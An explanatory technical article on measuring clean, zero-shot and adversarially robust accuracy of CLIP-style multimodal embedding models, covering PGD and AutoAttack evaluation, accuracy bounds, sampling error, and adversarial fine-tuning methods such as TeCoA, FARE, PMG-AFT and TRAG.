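# Measuring Clean Accuracy, Zero-Shot Transfer and Adversarial Robustness Together in Multimodal Embedding Models

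## What are clean, zero-shot and robust accuracy, and how is each computed?

A multimodal embedding model turns different kinds of data into vectors in one shared space. The network that does this for one kind of data is called an encoder, and the vector it produces is called an embedding. Training gives inputs with similar meanings similar embeddings, so the embedding of a dog photograph ends up near the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog". The best-known multimodal embedding model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 for images and text. ImageBind and LanguageBind add audio, video, thermal images and other data.

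Because class names are text, such a model can sort images into categories it was not trained on. It is also easy to fool. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked an undefended CLIP on 14 datasets, changing each pixel value by at most 2 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, a change too small for a person to see. Accuracy fell to 0.0% on 13 of the datasets and to 0.1% on the other. The usual defense is adversarial fine-tuning, or further training on attacked images, which tends to lower accuracy elsewhere. Researchers therefore judge the resulting model by its clean accuracy (on unaltered inputs), zero-shot accuracy (on datasets it never trained on) and robust accuracy (under attack).

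### How CLIP classifies

CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together to match images with their captions, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Classification reuses that skill. For an image $x$ and $K$ classes, one writes a short text $t_k$ for every class, embeds all the texts and the image, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector:

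$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)),\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. CLIP also multiplies the cosines by a learned constant (the temperature) and converts them to probabilities with a softmax. This changes the confidence of the prediction but not the predicted class. The same formula works for other types of input. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, apply it to audio, video, thermal images, point clouds and event-camera data, replacing $\psi(t_k)$ with a fixed "class centre" vector.

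The wording of $t_k$ is part of the classifier, so changing it can change accuracy even when the network's weights stay the same. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has one class for the construction crane and another for the bird, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Captions in CLIP's training data are also rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names. Averaging the embeddings of 80 templates per class added another 3.5 points. Each class still has one vector, which the tester computes once and reuses for every image.

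### Clean accuracy, on which dataset?

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\hat y(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Radford and colleagues call an evaluation "zero-shot" if the model did not train on the dataset, and the literature on CLIP has followed them. The term used to be stricter and meant that a classifier had seen no examples of the object categories. CLIP's zero-shot tests can include categories it has already seen, such as dogs. Radford and colleagues say that a general benchmark such as CIFAR-10 tests how well the model handles a different kind of picture more than how well it handles a new task.

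ImageNet is a zero-shot test for the original CLIP, and the best version scored 76.2% on it. After CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet to defend it against adversarial attacks, its ImageNet score no longer measures zero-shot transfer. The test photographs are still new to the model, but it has trained on the same 1,000 classes and the same sort of picture. Transfer can then be measured only on a held-out dataset, meaning one not used for fine-tuning.

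Fine-tuning can raise a model's clean accuracy on the tuning dataset while lowering it on others. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with TeCoA, a method that uses the dataset's labels. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, while the average over 13 held-out datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. A reader who saw only the ImageNet figure would think the defence had improved CLIP in general. The drop also varied between held-out datasets. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are car models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1%, but on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of ImageNet's own classes, it fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. The held-out average therefore depends on how many of the datasets closely resemble the tuning dataset.

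### The threat model and robust accuracy

To measure accuracy under attack one must first fix what the attacker may do. This is the threat model. In the norm-bounded version, the attacker may replace an input $x$ with any valid input $z$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget:

$$B_\epsilon(x)=\{z\in\mathcal D:\ \|z-x\|_p\le\epsilon\}$$

For images, $\mathcal D$ is the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The usual distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of $4/255$ therefore lets the attacker shift every value at once by up to 4 of the 255 steps, each in whichever direction does the most damage. Schlarmann and colleagues judge changes of $2/255$ completely imperceptible and think that an attentive user could notice changes of $4/255$. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a survey by Fu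 and Zhang (2026), reports that a budget of only $1/255$ cuts a smaller CLIP model's accuracy from 83.9% to 0.7% on Food101 and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101.

Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

$$R(\epsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\hat y(z)=y_i\ \text{ for every } z\in B_\epsilon(x_i)\big]$$

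At $\epsilon=0$ the attacker cannot change the input, so $R(0)=A$. Like clean accuracy, $R(\epsilon)$ can be measured on the tuning dataset or on held-out datasets. At $2/255$, the TeCoA encoder above scored 62.3% on ImageNet and averaged 43.6% on the held-out datasets.

As a toy example, suppose inputs are points $(x_1,x_2)$ in the plane, the encoder leaves them unchanged, and the class vectors are $(1,0)$ for class A, $(0,1)$ for B and $(-1,0)$ for C. The class vectors all have length 1, so ranking classes by cosine is the same as ranking them by dot product, and the dot products are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_1$. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can move each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. This shrinks the correct class's lead over any other class by at most $2\epsilon$, so the input is still classified correctly under every attack if $\epsilon$ is less than half of the smallest lead.

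| Input | True class | Scores for A, B, C | Unaltered | Smallest budget that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | A | 0.9, 0.1, −0.9 | correct | 0.40 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | A | 0.6, 0.4, −0.6 | correct | 0.10 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | B | 0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | correct | 0.30 |
| (−0.7, 0.6) | C | −0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | correct | 0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | B | 0.5, 0.3, −0.5 | wrong (A) | 0 |

Clean accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%. At a budget of 0.08, the input of class C is misclassified under attack, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 0.2, the input $(0.6, 0.4)$ is misclassified too, and robust accuracy drops to 40%.

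### How an attack searches: PGD

In the toy case, we can read off the worst point. A real encoder passes about 150,000 pixel values through many nonlinear layers, so testers can't try every $z$ and instead run an attack to search for the worst one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard attack. PGD searches $B_\epsilon(x)$ for the point with the highest loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. For CLIP, the class vectors stay fixed and only the image changes.

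1. Start at the image $x$, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the range $[x-\epsilon,\,x+\epsilon]$, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value.
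5. Repeat for a set number of steps, and count the attack as successful if the model now picks a wrong class.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

With budget 0.2 and step size 0.06, an attack on the toy input $(0.6, 0.4)$ moves it first to $(0.54, 0.46)$, which is still class A, and then to $(0.48, 0.52)$, which is class B. A tester who stopped after one step would have recorded this input as robust, and robust accuracy at 0.2 as 60% instead of 40%. An attack that is too weak makes a model look better than it is, and the result alone doesn't show that the attack was too weak.

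Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find inputs with much higher loss. They also acknowledged that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the worst input.

### What APGD and AutoAttack add

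In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness claims to PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets its own step size, so the tester chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and adds momentum from the previous move. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

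The trouble with cross-entropy is subtler. Write $z_k$ for the model's score for class $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\nabla_x z_k.$$

If the model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is nearly 1 and every other $p_k$ nearly 0, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack stands still. Multiplying all scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes no prediction. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.7%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. Croce and Hein then swapped in a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

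$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With a targeted version of this loss, which aims at one chosen wrong class at a time, accuracy dropped to 41.2%. The point bears on CLIP because the temperature, which training may raise to 100, multiplies its cosines in just this way. DLR has a limit of its own: it needs at least three classes (the targeted version, four), so on two-class datasets testers have to do without it.

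AutoAttack runs four attacks on every input:

- APGD with cross-entropy;
- APGD with targeted DLR, against nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class;
- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if it survives all four AutoAttack attacks. This is stricter than using the strongest single attack, since different attacks break different inputs. On one CIFAR-10 model, the strongest single attack, Square, reduced accuracy to 20.4%, and the four together reduced it to 18.5%. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, with a gap of more than 10 points for 13 of them. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test.

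### Upper and lower bounds

A misclassified $z$ proves that the input is not robust, but an attack can miss one that a better search would find. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy $R(\epsilon)$.

A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no $z$ within the budget changes the predicted class. Where the proof fails the input may still be robust, so the share of correctly classified inputs with a certificate is a lower bound:

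$$R_{\text{certified}}(\epsilon)\ \le\ R(\epsilon)\ \le\ R_{\text{attack}}(\epsilon)$$

A verified lower bound and an upper bound from an attack together show how uncertain a model's robust accuracy is. For one MNIST model at a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. The model's own paper had reported 96.38% from a weaker attack, which is at least 2.4 points too high. The robust accuracies of CLIP and bind-style encoders in Schlarmann and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and Fu and Zhang all come from attacks, so they are upper bounds, and we don't know how far they are above the true values. If defence X scores 50% and defence Y 45%, X may be more robust, or the attack may have worked less well on X.

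### Two checks that need no new experiment

The definition of $R(\epsilon)$ has two consequences that anyone can test against a published table.

*Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same inputs.* The unaltered input $x$ belongs to $B_\epsilon(x)$ because the attacker may change nothing. If the model is right on every point of $B_\epsilon(x)$, it is also right on $x$, so $R(\epsilon)\le A$.

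*Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.* If $\epsilon_1<\epsilon_2$, then $B_{\epsilon_1}(x)$ lies inside $B_{\epsilon_2}(x)$. A model that is correct on every perturbed input in the larger set is also correct on every one in the smaller set, so $R(\epsilon_2)\le R(\epsilon_1)$.

Both hold for the true worst case. Measured values can break them, since an attack may fail at $4/255$ on an input where it succeeded at $2/255$. A careful tester prevents this by counting inputs the model gets wrong without any attack as failures, and by counting every success at a small budget as a success at larger ones. If a table breaks a check, the attack was too weak, the inputs differed, or there is a mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defences, gives evaluators the same rule, that an attack whose success rate drops as the budget grows is likely flawed.

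Accuracy at several budgets is therefore more informative than accuracy at one, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the whole curve. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) recommend extending it until accuracy reaches zero, since an attacker without limits can replace the image with one of another class. Accuracy must fall nearly to zero by $\epsilon=0.5$, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so it can be right only on images that have that label. These make up 0.1% of a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, and any higher accuracy reported at that budget is an error.

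### Sampling error

Attacks are slow, so testers often run them on a sample. If a model's accuracy on the full dataset is $a$, its accuracy on $n$ randomly drawn inputs has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At $a=45\%$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval is about ±3 points. At $n=20$, the standard error is 11 points and the interval runs from about 23% to 67%. The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For example, a model that gets 0 of 1,000 attacked inputs right has an estimated standard error of zero, but its true accuracy could be as high as 0.3%.

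Comparing two defences on the same inputs is more precise than the formula suggests, because the standard error depends on how often only one of them is right. If one defence scores 45% and another 42% on separate samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the 3-point difference is 2.2 points. If both are tested on the same 1,000 images, and only the better defence gets 50 of them right while only the other gets 20 right, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points and the 3-point lead is convincing. Few papers publish the counts needed for this calculation.

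Sampling error also decides which violations of the two checks deserve attention. Schlarmann and colleagues report 50.0% clean accuracy for one of their defended encoders on PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images with and without tumours, and 50.2% under attack at both $2/255$ and $4/255$. Robust accuracy above clean accuracy looks impossible. But they measured clean accuracy on the whole dataset and robust accuracy on 1,000 images, and a difference of 0.2 points is far below the standard error of 1.6. (The encoder may well be giving nearly every image the same label. That is a perfectly robust thing to do, and useless.)

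Liao and colleagues report that one of their defended models scores 74.5% on clean inputs from LLVIP, a two-class set of thermal images, but 93.0%, 97.6% and 98.6% under attack at $2/255$, $4/255$ and $8/255$. These results fail both checks, because worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy or rise as the attack budget grows. Sampling error cannot explain them, since with 1,000 test images the first increase alone is more than ten standard errors. The 98.6% is therefore not the defended model's worst-case accuracy. The undefended encoder's accuracy on the same dataset falls as expected, from 72.9% to 8.9%, 1.6% and 0.2%.

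## Why does adversarial fine-tuning lower accuracy on tasks it did not train on?

Adversarial fine-tuning changes an encoder's weights to lower a training loss. In TeCoA, the earliest such method for CLIP, that loss depends only on the classes of the tuning dataset, so it does not penalize weight changes that reduce accuracy on other classes. Later methods add a term that penalizes differences between the new encoder and the original CLIP, which recovers much but not all of the lost accuracy.

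### TeCoA

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. At each training step, PGD searches within the perturbation budget for the image $z$ with the highest loss, and the optimiser then changes the image encoder's weights to lower the loss on that $z$. The text encoder stays frozen. The loss is cross-entropy over the $K$ classes of the tuning dataset, with $\tau$ for the constant by which CLIP multiplies its cosines:

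$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(y,z)=-\log\frac{e^{\tau\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\tau\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}},\qquad \min_\phi\sum_i\max_{z\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}L_{\text{TeCoA}}(y_i,z)$$

According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the alignment between images and texts. TeCoA trains the encoder to move the embeddings of attacked images towards the text embedding of their class, which keeps its output comparable with text. Mao and colleagues report that TeCoA raised robustness over the undefended CLIP by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They trained for ten epochs with two PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) trains TeCoA for two epochs with ten PGD steps, settings that Schlarmann and colleagues found to work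 better.

### What the TeCoA loss leaves free

Schlarmann and colleagues criticize this loss for two reasons. One is that it uses only the text vectors of ImageNet's classes, so fine-tuning can distort an image's similarity to other texts without raising the loss.

In a three-dimensional toy example, the tuning classes are "dog" at $(1,0,0)$ and "cat" at $(0,1,0)$, and a later user wants to sort the same pictures into "day" at $(0,0,1)$ and "night" at $(0,0,-1)$. The original encoder places a picture of a dog in daylight at $(0.6,0,0.8)$. If fine-tuning moves it to $(0.6,0,-0.8)$, its cosines with "dog" and "cat" are still 0.6 and 0, so the TeCoA loss does not change, but the picture is now classified as "night". ImageNet's 1,000 class vectors outnumber the dimensions of CLIP's embedding (512 or 768 in the encoders discussed here), so few directions are likely to have no effect on the loss,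 though some can still affect it much less than others.

The other criticism is that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so fine-tuning could move the picture's vector to $(6,0,8)$, ten times as far from the origin, without increasing the loss. This matters for models such as LLaVA, which answers questions about images and takes in both the length and direction of CLIP's vectors. A change in length can't explain lower zero-shot classification accuracy, because zero-shot classification also uses cosine similarity.

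Schlarmann and colleagues derive both criticisms from the form of the loss. Their accuracy figures are consistent with the first criticism, but also with other explanations.

### FARE and its theorem

Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. It compares the attacked image's embedding with the one that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ gives the unaltered image:

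$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{z\in B_\epsilon(x)}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The attacker may leave the image unchanged, so this loss is never smaller than $\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the new and old embeddings of the clean image. A low loss therefore means that the encoder is stable under attack and close to the original on clean input. In the toy example, moving the embedding to $(0.6,0,-0.8)$ makes the loss at least 2.56, and moving it to $(6,0,8)$ makes the loss at least 81.

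Schlarmann and colleagues prove that closeness in this sense also preserves the cosines that classification uses. For every image $x$ and every text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned encoder. The proof is short. Scale both image embeddings to length 1. A cosine is then a dot product with a text vector of length 1, so it cannot change by more than the distance between the two scaled embeddings. The triangle inequality bounds that distance by the right-hand side.

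The bound holds for any text, including class names not used in training. If an embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its cosine with any text embedding changes by at most 0.1, so a class that led by more than 0.2 remains the prediction. The same proof works if the fine-tuned encoder receives an attacked image in place of $x$, so a small FARE loss also limits how much an attack can change the cosines.

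But the theorem only shows that a small movement of the embedding produces a small change in cosines. It doesn't imply that the movement will be small on new images. Fine-tuning makes the loss small on ImageNet photographs, and we can only hope that the encoder behaves similarly on other images.

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, measured how far fine-tuning moves CLIP's embeddings. They fine-tuned the small ViT-B/32 encoder on ImageNet with several methods and compared embeddings before and after on 15 held-out datasets. For clean images, the mean squared distance between FARE's embeddings and the original ones, all scaled to length 1, was 0.161. That is a distance of about 0.4, so the theorem allows a cosine similarity to change by up to about 0.4. This bound is too loose to be much use for CLIP,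 which can multiply cosine similarities by as much as 100 before converting them to probabilities. At that value, a lead of 0.05 makes one class about 150 times as probable as another. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why FARE keeps most of its accuracy on held-out datasets.

Tying the fine-tuned model to the original embedding, as FARE does, can fail to preserve accuracy on data far from ImageNet. On Caltech101, which consists mostly of everyday objects, Cui and colleagues measured 86.5% clean accuracy for FARE and 88.7% for the original model. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, FARE scored 17.6% and the original 43.7%. TeCoA, which lacks this tie, scored 19.6% on EuroSAT, so the tie did not help there.

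In Schlarmann and colleagues' own test with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, FARE trained at 2/255 averaged 67.0% clean accuracy on the held-out datasets, compared with 60.0% for TeCoA, and the two had almost the same robust accuracy. FARE's exact distance measure seems to matter little, since replacing the squared distance with a sum of absolute differences left the held-out clean average of a ViT-B/32 encoder at 48.6%.

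### PMG-AFT

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, kept TeCoA's loss and added two terms. Their method, PMG-AFT, minimises

$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P_{\text{Org}}(z)\big)+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(z)\,\|\,P(x)\big),$$

where $P$ is the list of class probabilities from the encoder in training and $P_{\text{Org}}$ the same from the original CLIP. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions agree and grows as they differ. The $\alpha$ term pulls the encoder towards the original CLIP's predictions, and the $\beta$ term pulls its predictions on an attacked image towards its own predictions on the clean one. Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1.

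The original CLIP receives the attacked image $z$ here, whereas in FARE it receives the clean one. This is an odd choice because the two encoders are identical at the start of training, so an image that fools one also fools the other. The $\alpha$ term then pulls the model being trained towards a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images, and tested it on TinyImageNet and 15 held-out datasets. The attacks had a budget of 1/255.

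| Encoder | Clean accuracy, 16 datasets | Under PGD (10 steps) | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.0% | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered images | 54.8% | 13.8% | – |
| TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% | 10.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7% | 32.0% | 17.9% |

PMG-AFT beats TeCoA in every column, though AutoAttack removes nearly half of the robust accuracy that PGD had left it. (In the clean results for single datasets, the PCAM entries for TeCoA and PMG-AFT repeat their Stanford Cars figures, and both are lower than the same encoder's robust accuracy on PCAM. The averages above come out right only with PCAM values near 54% and 58%, so the mistake is probably confined to those two entries.)

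Wang and colleagues also added the terms one at a time. The $\alpha$ term, which holds the encoder to its old predictions, alone raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3%, close to the original model's 60.0%, but raised robust accuracy under PGD only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the $\beta$ term raised robust accuracy to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. These results are better evidence about the cause than an argument from the form of a loss, because they show how much less clean accuracy the same training loses when the $\alpha$ term is added.

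Another of their comparisons provides weak evidence against FARE. When they matched the original encoder's features by L2 distance instead of matching its predictions, clean accuracy fell to 38.3%, lower than with TeCoA, which does not tie the model to the original. The evidence is weak because the target was the original's features on attacked images, and a weight that suits a divergence between probabilities may be far too large for a distance between features.

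### How much of the damage comes from the attacks?

In Wang and colleagues' results, fine-tuning on unaltered TinyImageNet pictures lowered average clean accuracy by 5.2 points, and TeCoA lowered it by 13.0. If fine-tuning on a narrow dataset lowers accuracy equally in both cases, it accounts for about 40% of TeCoA's drop, and the attacks account for the rest.

Wang and colleagues attribute both parts to overfitting. They measured how far each encoder's weights moved from the original CLIP's and found that the weights moved further when training included attacks. This is consistent with overfitting, but it doesn't show that the larger movement caused the loss of accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues came closer to showing this when they trained FARE at 4/255 with two learning rates to choose their settings. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. The tenfold larger rate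 raised ImageNet accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2% and lowered average clean accuracy on the held-out datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%.

Training against stronger attacks also lowers clean accuracy more. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned TeCoA encoders at four perturbation budgets and measured average clean accuracy over 16 datasets, where the original CLIP scores 65.6%. The TeCoA encoders scored 56.3% after training at 1/255, 49.2% at 2/255, 42.9% at 3/255 and 37.5% at 4/255. PMG-AFT's average fell from 59.6% at 1/255 to 42.0% at 4/255. Wang and colleagues had reported that a larger budget left clean accuracy almost unaffected, but they tuned on TinyImageNet and tested this on only a few datasets.

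### Where in the network is the damage?

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in the encoder the robustness and the loss of accuracy arise. CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In these blocks, a step called attention mixes information between patches. Nie and colleagues replaced parts of the original CLIP, starting from the input end, with the matching parts of a FARE or TeCoA encoder, and measured accuracy after each replacement.

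The original model scored 0% on Caltech256 under attack at 4/255. Replacing only its patch layer with FARE's raised accuracy to 55.0%, and replacing the first attention step as well raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little. On Flowers102, a held-out set of flower species, clean and robust accuracy both declined as the replacement extended to deeper layers, and the same happened on Food101 and Stanford Cars. On held-out datasets of general objects such as CIFAR-10 and Caltech101, clean accuracy fell as the early layers were replaced and then levelled off.

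Nie and colleagues conclude that the early layers provide the robustness, while the deep layers overfit to the content of ImageNet. Overfitting is their interpretation, and the difference between datasets fits it, since the general objects resemble ImageNet's classes more than flower species or car models do. They also found that FARE's patch layer amplifies coarse structure and suppresses fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies. The output of its first attention step is nearly the same for any picture. The average cosine similarity between the outputs for a random image and a plain white one is 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP. Unlike these measurements, their explanation of why this helps, that white regions absorb small perturbations, is a guess. It is not obviously right, because an attacker can darken a white pixel by 4 steps like any other.

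Their defence, R-Adapt, follows from this picture. It leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen, blurs the input slightly, and mixes a fixed array $A$ into the output $h$ of the first attention step, giving $\alpha A+\beta h$. In the simplest version, $A$ is the original CLIP's own response to a white image. In R-Adapt⁺, Nie and colleagues train $A$ on 2,000 attacked ImageNet pictures, and use $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$. They report these averages over 16 datasets, with attacks at 4/255:

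| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 57.2% |

The robust accuracies are suspiciously high. TeCoA loses only 1.4 points under attack here, whereas the TeCoA encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at the same budget fell from 54.2% to 31.9% on their held-out datasets. Under PGD, Nie and colleagues report 48.7%, 48.6% and 48.4% for TeCoA at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, so quadrupling the budget lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. R-Adapt⁺ also scores lower under plain PGD (53.5%) than under the supposedly stronger AutoAttack.

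All of these results would be expected if the attacks were computed on the undefended CLIP and the resulting images were then shown to the other encoders. The paper does not specify which encoder was attacked. If it was the undefended one, the layer experiment may show only that changing the first layers spoils an attack made for the old ones, whether or not the new ones are robust.

The clean accuracies don't depend on the attack, so the finding that deeper replacement damages accuracy on Flowers102, Food101 and Stanford Cars still holds. R-Adapt's high clean average is less informative, since an encoder that barely differs from CLIP should keep CLIP's accuracy. Even so, in a test of R-Adapt's components, the blur and the fixed array together lowered clean accuracy from 90.8% to 80.6% on Food101 and from 54.8% to 46.2% on EuroSAT.

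### Which changes to the embedding do harm?

Cui and colleagues examined the encoder's output instead. Let $r$ be an image embedding and $s_i$ the embedding of text $i$, all normalized to length 1. Fine-tuning and attack together move the embedding by $\Delta r=r_{\text{FT}}(z)-r_{\text{Org}}(x)$, where $x$ is the clean image and $z$ the attacked one. This changes text $i$'s lead over text $j$ in similarity to the image by $(s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta r$. Movement perpendicular to $s_i-s_j$ leaves that lead unchanged, so the effect on accuracy depends on the direction of the drift as well as its size.

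Matching features, as FARE does, penalises $\|\Delta r\|^2$ and treats all directions alike. Matching predictions on the original's clean output, a close relative of PMG-AFT, comes for small movements to a penalty of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{4}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\big((s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta r\big)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the original CLIP gives to text $i$. This concentrates on directions that separate classes, but only the classes on the list, and mainly the probable ones. If CLIP gives a picture 90% for dog, 9% for wolf and 1% for crane, the direction between dog and wolf has a weight of $0.9\times0.09=0.081$, and the direction between wolf and crane 0.0009. A later task that depends on telling wolves from cranes has almost no protection from this picture.

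Their method, TRAG, uses the text encoder to set how heavily it penalizes each direction. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, they calculate the matrix $J_j$ of derivatives of the text embedding with respect to the vectors that represent the name's words. The penalty matrix for name $j$ is $W_j=(J_jJ_j^\top/n_j)^{1/2}$, where $n_j$ is the number of word pieces in the name. It gives more weight to directions in which the text embedding moves easily. For each image, TRAG averages these matrices, with more weight on names whose embeddings in the original CLIP are similar to that of the clean image. It then rescales the average to a fixed total to get $M_x$, and adds $\lambda\,\Delta r^\top M_x\,\Delta r$ to the TeCoA loss. The hypothesis is that the directions in which a text embedding moves easily are the ones that carry meaning, including meanings outside ImageNet. They found some support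 for this beforehand, since these matrices resemble the spread of class names in other datasets more closely than the penalties from feature or prediction matching do.

Cui and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-B/32, with training and attacks at 2/255, and attacked with two forms of APGD. Their averages include ImageNet, but all the defences trained on it, so the table averages only the 15 held-out datasets. The drift column gives the mean squared distance from the original embedding on clean images. AGFT, an earlier method from the same group, trains towards the original CLIP's softened predictions instead of labels.

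| Encoder | Drift | Held-out clean accuracy | Held-out robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 0.444 | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 0.354 | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| FARE | 0.161 | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| AGFT | 0.599 | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| TRAG | 0.242 | 58.8% | 34.7% |

TRAG's lead over FARE in clean accuracy is 1.7 points without ImageNet. Including ImageNet widens the lead to 2.5 points because TRAG trains on ImageNet's labels and scores 71.2% there, compared with 56.9% for FARE.

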